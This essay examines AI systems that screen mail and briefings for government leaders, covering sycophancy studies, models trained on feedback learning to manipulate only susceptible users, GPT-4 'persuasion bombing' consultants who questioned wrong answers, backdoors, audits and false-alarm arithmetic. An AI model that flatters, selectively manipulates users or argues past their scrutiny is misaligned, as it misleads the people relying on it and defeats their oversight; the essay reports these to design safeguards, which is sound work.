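Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, ran a small trial in early 2024 that was closer to the work of a private office. Its staff and an AI model called Llama 2 each summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that an AI had written some of them. The staff's summaries got 81% of the available marks, while the AI's, which often missed nuance and context, got 47%. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is now far out of date, so the score is weak evidence about today's models. But a government could repeat the trial in a few weeks with current models and real ministerial submissions, and would learn more about its own red boxes than it could from either of the larger studies.

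### Flattery and arguing back

A summary can also be wrong because it tells readers what they want to hear. Companies train AI systems partly on what users like, which gives the systems much the same incentive to agree that Prendergast's yes-men have.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Myra Cheng and colleagues then tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also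 trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers more highly, so a company that trains on ratings will tend to make its models more flattering.

Training an AI on users' approval can also teach it to flatter selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An office that tested such a system on its sceptical staff might find nothing wrong, even if the system would flatter a minister who loves praise.

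An AI may argue harder for a wrong answer when a person questions it, which limits the value of this obvious precaution. At Boston Consulting Group, 72 consultants questioned GPT-4's work while using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, when a consultant questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it, even when the answer was wrong. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented him and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After that it combined claims of credibility, further arguments and friendly talk of what "we" had found.

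GPT-4 told consultants that their assessment was correct but went on defending its own, so its persistence does not contradict the research on flattery, in which AI agrees too readily. A leader who asked such a system whether its summary was fair would get a pleasant reply but learn almost nothing about the summary.

One task with a 2023 model is too little evidence for one researcher's conclusion that the whole idea of keeping a human in charge of checking AI is "compromised". The consultants were mostly asking GPT-4 to confirm its own answers. Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to use a second AI as a critic. The second AI, like a second adviser, would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. A private secretary who doubts an AI's summary of the engineer's letter can more simply read the letter and phone the engineer.

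## Writing the rules for an AI screener

A private secretary can phone the engineer only if her letter reaches him. Once an AI screener can stop letters, whether hers gets through depends on rules somebody wrote beforehand. Governments don't seem to have published any such rules.

Recent proposals mostly treat AI as an adviser to leaders rather than a gatekeeper. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join his cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Middle East AI News says the cabinet had already tried it out. The system would also sit on the boards of federal bodies and government companies, without a vote, according to The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving leaders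 AI forecasts during crises.

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a system built for the president alone. The president would see one screen, and separate AI agents behind it would handle briefings, legal analysis and criticism of plans. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, was responding to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), which discussed AI that carries the president's preferences down to every official. DiNapoli expects a bigger change from AI that carries information up to the president. Such a system would become a gatekeeper once the president stopped reading anything else.

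### What the leader authorises

Nixon's staff took his dislike of long memos as permission to cut them, but had to guess how much to cut. A prime minister with an AI screener should write down what it may do, on which subjects, and what it must always let through. The items it must always let through might include resignations, accusations against senior officials and complaints about the screener. The permission should also expire after about six months, so that the prime minister has to reconsider it.

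Written limits work with aides partly because an aide who meets an unforeseen case can ask, or guess from years of knowing the prime minister. An AI screener told to "hold back cranks" might apply its own interpretation of "crank" to 2,000 items a day before anyone found out what that interpretation was. However, staff can test the rule on last month's post and show the prime minister what the screener would have held back, which they can't do with a new aide.

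American law would leave most of this to the president. DiNapoli points out that most restrictions on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president doesn't have to follow. But government lawyers have concluded that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill, so an AI could presumably sort the papers about a bill but not make that decision.

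### Which routes it covers

John Kelly controlled the documents that reached Trump but not his phone, so the screener should cover the routes that strangers can use in bulk, such as letters, email and messages. A few named people, perhaps the deputy prime minister, the head of intelligence and the auditor, should be able to bypass it, because Israel got its best warning in 1973 from a service outside Military Intelligence. Visitors need a human check, since a manipulator who fails by email can ask for a meeting.

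Secret papers probably need a separate system. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, uses AI for summaries on foreign policy but says the state can't use commercial programs directly on confidential material, according to Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan a explicat cum îl ajută inteligența artificială la Cotroceni*. However, a screener without access to secret intelligence will miss contradictions between it and the letters it screens.

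A leader can also get round the screener by using their own chatbot. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, a member of parliament, accused him of framing the question to get the answer he wanted. Lee's office said he was only checking legal facts. Trump has said that he uses AI too, but he declined to tell reporters how (The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026)).

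A leader who consults a chatbot could show staff the question and the answer before acting, much as James Baker wanted Reagan to handle his private meetings. Lee's critics were able to attack his use of Gemini because he had made it public.

A bypass is useful only if it works when the main route fails. Gatekeepers in different offices usually have different habits, but the offices may all use the same AI. Japan's Gennai platform is available to about 180,000 civil servants, according to UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, which relays The Japan Times. If one model labels the engineer a crank in the water ministry, the Treasury and Downing Street, the prime minister effectively has one route instead of three.

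### Blocking, delaying and labelling

The earlier cases suggest that an AI screener should block only proven forgeries, delay an item when the decision can wait, and otherwise pass it on with a warning that gives the reason. An AI with wider power to block would have to raise very few false alarms, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 2,000 items arrive each day and 1% are manipulative, which makes 20 manipulative items and 1,980 sound ones. The screener catches 90% of the manipulative items and wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones:

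0.90 × 20 = 18 manipulative items stopped

0.05 × 1,980 = 99 sound items stopped

The screener withholds 117 items, and 85% of them are sound. It correctly passes on 95% of sound items, but there are so many sound items that the 5% it withholds outnumber the unsound items it catches.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% leaves about 28 items withheld, 18 of them manipulative. Raising the catch rate to 100% instead would stop only two more manipulative items and would still withhold the 99 sound ones. An office buying a screener that can block items should therefore examine its false alarm rate closely.

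It could also use two screeners and withhold an item only when both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, they stop about 16 manipulative items (0.9² × 20) and only five sound ones (0.05² × 1,980). But two copies of one model may make the same mistakes. If each screener has a false alarm rate *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both wrongly stop a sound item is:

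*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation on questions built around common misconceptions. It averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With those figures, the example becomes:

| Arrangement | Manipulative items stopped, of 20 | Sound items stopped, of 1,980 |
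|---|---|---|
| One screener, 5% false alarms | 18 | 99 |
| One screener, 0.5% false alarms | 18 | 10 |
| Two must agree, independent mistakes | 16 | 5 |
| Two must agree, correlation 0.40 | 17 | 43 |
| Two must agree, correlation 0.68 | 17 | 69 |
| Two must agree, identical mistakes | 18 | 99 |

Begin and colleagues used small models on a different task, so the figures 43 and 69 are only illustrations. Better models may not help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

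*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. In that case, a second supplier's model might still stop a sincere letter that reads like a scam.

Another proposal is to give AI advisers different personalities. Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, describes two such advisers built by a colleague at Thomson Reuters, a company that sells AI tools. One responds like an engineer and the other like a finance director, and they produced different questions about the same $9.5 billion acquisition. Begin and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving ten copies of a model roles such as sceptic and domain expert. Without roles, the ten copies had been equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters, and the roles raised that to about two.

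If the first screener labels items instead of blocking them, the prime minister can still read the 99 sound ones. Blocking is worthwhile only if reading one manipulative item does at least 5.5 times as much harm as losing one sound item (99 ÷ 18). That might be true on an average day, but not when one of the 99 is the engineer's letter.

Labels have their own problems. The prime minister will probably skip an item labelled "manipulative", so the label has the same effect as blocking it. If he discovers that 85% of the labels are wrong, he may start to ignore them, and the 18 manipulative items will get through. The two that the screener missed arrive without a label and look approved, much as the hoax caller did to Meloni. A better label would read, "About 15% of flagged items turn out to be manipulative. This one mentions a deadline nobody has confirmed."

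Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes "guardian angels" that choose among doing nothing, showing a subtle visual cue, asking a gentle question, giving an explicit warning and, optionally, alerting a trusted outsider. Forethought has also suggested tools that highlight misleading sentences, show a source's track record and trace where a claim came from. These tools would give the prime minister something he can check.

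He also has to decide how much a label should change his mind. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser who is honest with a known probability and otherwise tries to do as much damage as possible. On a true-or-false question, the leader should ignore the adviser if he is more likely to be dishonest than honest, because a saboteur could reverse enough answers to make the reports worthless. If the adviser is more likely to be honest, the leader can accept moderate reports but should treat extreme ones as less extreme. If the screener reports a 99% chance of forgery, the leader might act as if it had reported 80%, which would justify a phone call but not throwing the letter away. However, nobody knows the chance that a screener is honest, and most faulty screeners wouldn't be trying to cause harm.

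AI advice may make people stop asking questions, whereas a private secretary's warning usually prompts more. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example with three kinds of patient. Treatment is valuable for severe cases, slightly useful for low-risk ones and harmful for the rest. Without AI, the doctor orders tests. If an AI identifies the severe cases perfectly, she treats those and stops testing everyone else, so the low-risk patients go untreated. The quality of her decisions falls by about 17.6%, although she is still better off overall because she avoids the cost of testing. A prime minister who reads that a letter is "not a forgery" might similarly forget to ask whether what it says is right.

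Delays should end automatically. The screener could hold an item until six in the evening, then release it unless a named official renews the hold in writing. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, suggests having the system pause a high-risk decision until someone asks for more evidence, inspects the sources or writes down a reason for approving it. That would suit the dam contract better than holding the letter, because it delays the signature without delaying the information.

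### Showing the leader the rejected items

An AI screener, like an aide, should tell the leader when it withholds something. It could send him a daily list of what it held back, with a reason for each item and a link to the original. At ten seconds an item, a list of 117 takes almost 20 minutes to read and a list of 28 takes less than five. A leader will probably read the short list and delegate the long one, so the false alarm rate also affects whether he can supervise the screener himself.

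Niu proposes a similar record for AI systems that search documents. The record would list what the system found but excluded and what it cut for length, with standard codes for the reasons. Incoming post is easier to record because the office has all 2,000 items and can account for each one.

But a screener can also withhold an item by ranking it low. Niu describes how eunuchs at China's Tang court could control the order in which reports reached the emperor without falsifying them. If a report of famine arrived after he had approved a military campaign, it couldn't influence his decision. An item ranked 1,900th is similarly unlikely to influence a decision, so the list of withheld items should include everything below the point where the prime minister stopped reading.

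The list could also mislead the leader if the screener writes it, so it should quote the first sentence of each letter. A leader can question a secretary whose reason he doubts, but if he doubts an AI's reason he should open the letter, because questioning the AI may only produce more arguments for it.

### Who audits it

The auditor should be independent of whoever runs the screener, for the same reasons as with a human office. Even if the office uses a second AI as the auditor, people should read at least a sample themselves. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

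In the invented example, a sample of ten withheld items would almost certainly reveal the false alarms. The misses are much harder to find, because only two of the 1,883 items that got through are manipulative, and a random sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also send in manipulative letters of his own and count how many get through.

Last year's audit of an aide is still somewhat useful this year, because people's habits change slowly. But a supplier, or anyone able to edit an AI's instructions, can change the AI overnight. The office should therefore use a fixed version and repeat the same tests before every change. Niu adds that the people who can stop a release shouldn't depend on the people improving the system's scores, and should have a record of stopping some releases.

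Tests may still miss a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the AI's behaviour under particular conditions. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask how a government could be confident that a system it buys has none. They also ask whether inspectors general, who investigate US departments from within, have the powers and skills to oversee such systems. Both questions are still open. People outside government can file information requests or ask parliamentary questions, but governments sometimes reveal little in response, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

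### When the leader overrules the screener

A screener should object openly, as Trump's White House lawyers did over Sidney Powell. It should state its objection once, release the item and record that the leader overruled it. It must not then rank similar items lower without telling the leader.

Applying this rule to an AI creates a new risk if the system learns from being overruled. A prime minister who releases every flattering letter that the screener flags will teach it to stop flagging flattery. Staff should review his decisions before using them to adjust the system.

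The prime minister is also most likely to overrule a correct warning after manipulation has worked. Wei Dai's patient correspondent would benefit if the prime minister exempted a dear friend's letters from screening. The prime minister could agree in advance that he can release any single item at once, but that changing the rules takes a day and a second signature.

A leader can also look for an AI that agrees with him. Engelland recounts how the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games company, wanted to avoid a $250 million payout. A colleague warned him that his plan would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive bypassed his lawyers, got a detailed strategy from ChatGPT, followed it and lost in a Delaware court.

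Other leaders may rarely overrule the AI. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of an AI's advice. Niu would remedy this by attaching a counter-argument to every recommendation and recording which of the two the leader chose.

### How an AI differs from an aide

*Logs.* An AI screener can record every item, instruction and result with almost no extra work, whereas Clinton's staff decided that merely tracking the president's questions wasn't worth the time. This is a strong advantage for the AI, provided someone outside the office can read the logs. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act would cover some of the logs, and that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential system that didn't keep them. A president could still try to keep the logs private by claiming executive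 privilege.

*Speed.* An AI can read a warning at three in the morning and recheck a month's post after a rule changes. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will let governments act before courts can intervene. For screening alone, speed is still an advantage, because an office can add a pause wherever it wants one. But mistakes also spread quickly, and a badly worded instruction could affect 2,000 items in a morning.

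*Identical errors.* Aides have the advantage here because they are less likely to all make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of these were presumably weak applicants whom human recruiters would also have rejected, so AI errors don't explain the whole gap. When offices share a model, though, correcting it can fix the mistake in all of them at once.

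An AI screener has no career or reputation to protect. A contractor can't bribe it with the promise of a job, and it has no reason to hide a failure from a boss who decides its promotion. It may still flatter, because training on users' approval can produce flattery without any ambition. It also lacks a restraint that reputation places on aides, who risk losing their colleagues' confidence if they slant a paper.

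A human aide's greatest advantage over an AI screener is probably the ability to resign in protest. It took a threat of resignations to stop Trump from promoting Jeffrey Clark. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI to obey the president and keep his secrets unless the law requires otherwise. If the prime minister's chief of staff tells a clerk to discard every letter from geologists, the clerk may refuse or call a newspaper, but an AI may carry out the instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make an AI report abuses to Congress automatically. That would help, but a leader with something to hide would have good reason to choose a different product.

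Dependence on a supplier is another reason to prefer aides. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company wanted to limit surveillance and military uses of its models. The Pentagon classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, The Decoder reports. MGR Online's *CIA เร่งเครื่องพัฒนา AI เสริมทัพข่าวกรอง สู้ศึกสายลับและคู่แข่งจีน* reports that Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that in April an appeals court refused the company's emergency request to suspend the label. A prime minister could lose his screener in a similar quarrel that had nothing to do with his post. Running a copy on government computers would reduce this risk, but the supplier would still have trained the model. The office should also keep enough people who know how to do the work by hand.

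### The case against having one

The 18 manipulative items an AI screener stops overstate its value, because a leader's staff would have caught some of them anyway. Suppose aides already catch 12 of the 20 manipulative items by making phone calls. If the screener catches 90% of the other eight, it adds about seven, but it still stops 99 sound items, or about 14 for each extra manipulative one. The screener compares better if it reads material that staff have no time for, but then nobody else has read what it rejects.

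The office may also be unable to tell whether the screener works. Niu points out that few problems appear on record whether an intermediary solves them or hides them. In ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, governments with more advanced online services were less likely to have any AI failure listed in a public database. Their systems may have been safer, or their failures less visible. The data can't show which, and the pattern itself is uncertain because it comes from only ten countries.

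People may also stop thinking about what they approve. The Ming emperor Hongwu abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power for himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so secretaries began attaching a proposed answer to each document. In Niu's account, the emperor kept the right to reject the drafts, but in practice they became the decisions. Something similar may happen with AI text. The Korea Times reports that a summary of an amendment by the congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna accidentally included text generated by Claude, which suggests that nobody had read it closely. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* adds that AI can sway the human judgement meant to control it.

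A single AI screener is also a tempting target. Günter Guillaume spent years getting close to Brandt but saw only some of his papers. Someone who gained control of the screener's instructions could influence everything it handled, and no colleague would notice him behaving oddly.

Most of these objections are weaker if the AI only labels items and suggests checks, while people decide what to withhold. Labelling would fail, however, if a letter were so persuasive that reading it would harm the prime minister's judgment even with a label attached. Only blocking the letter would help then, but auditors would have to read the blocked letters too, so the office would depend on a screener it couldn't safely check. Persuasion experiments so far have found nothing close to that level of persuasiveness.
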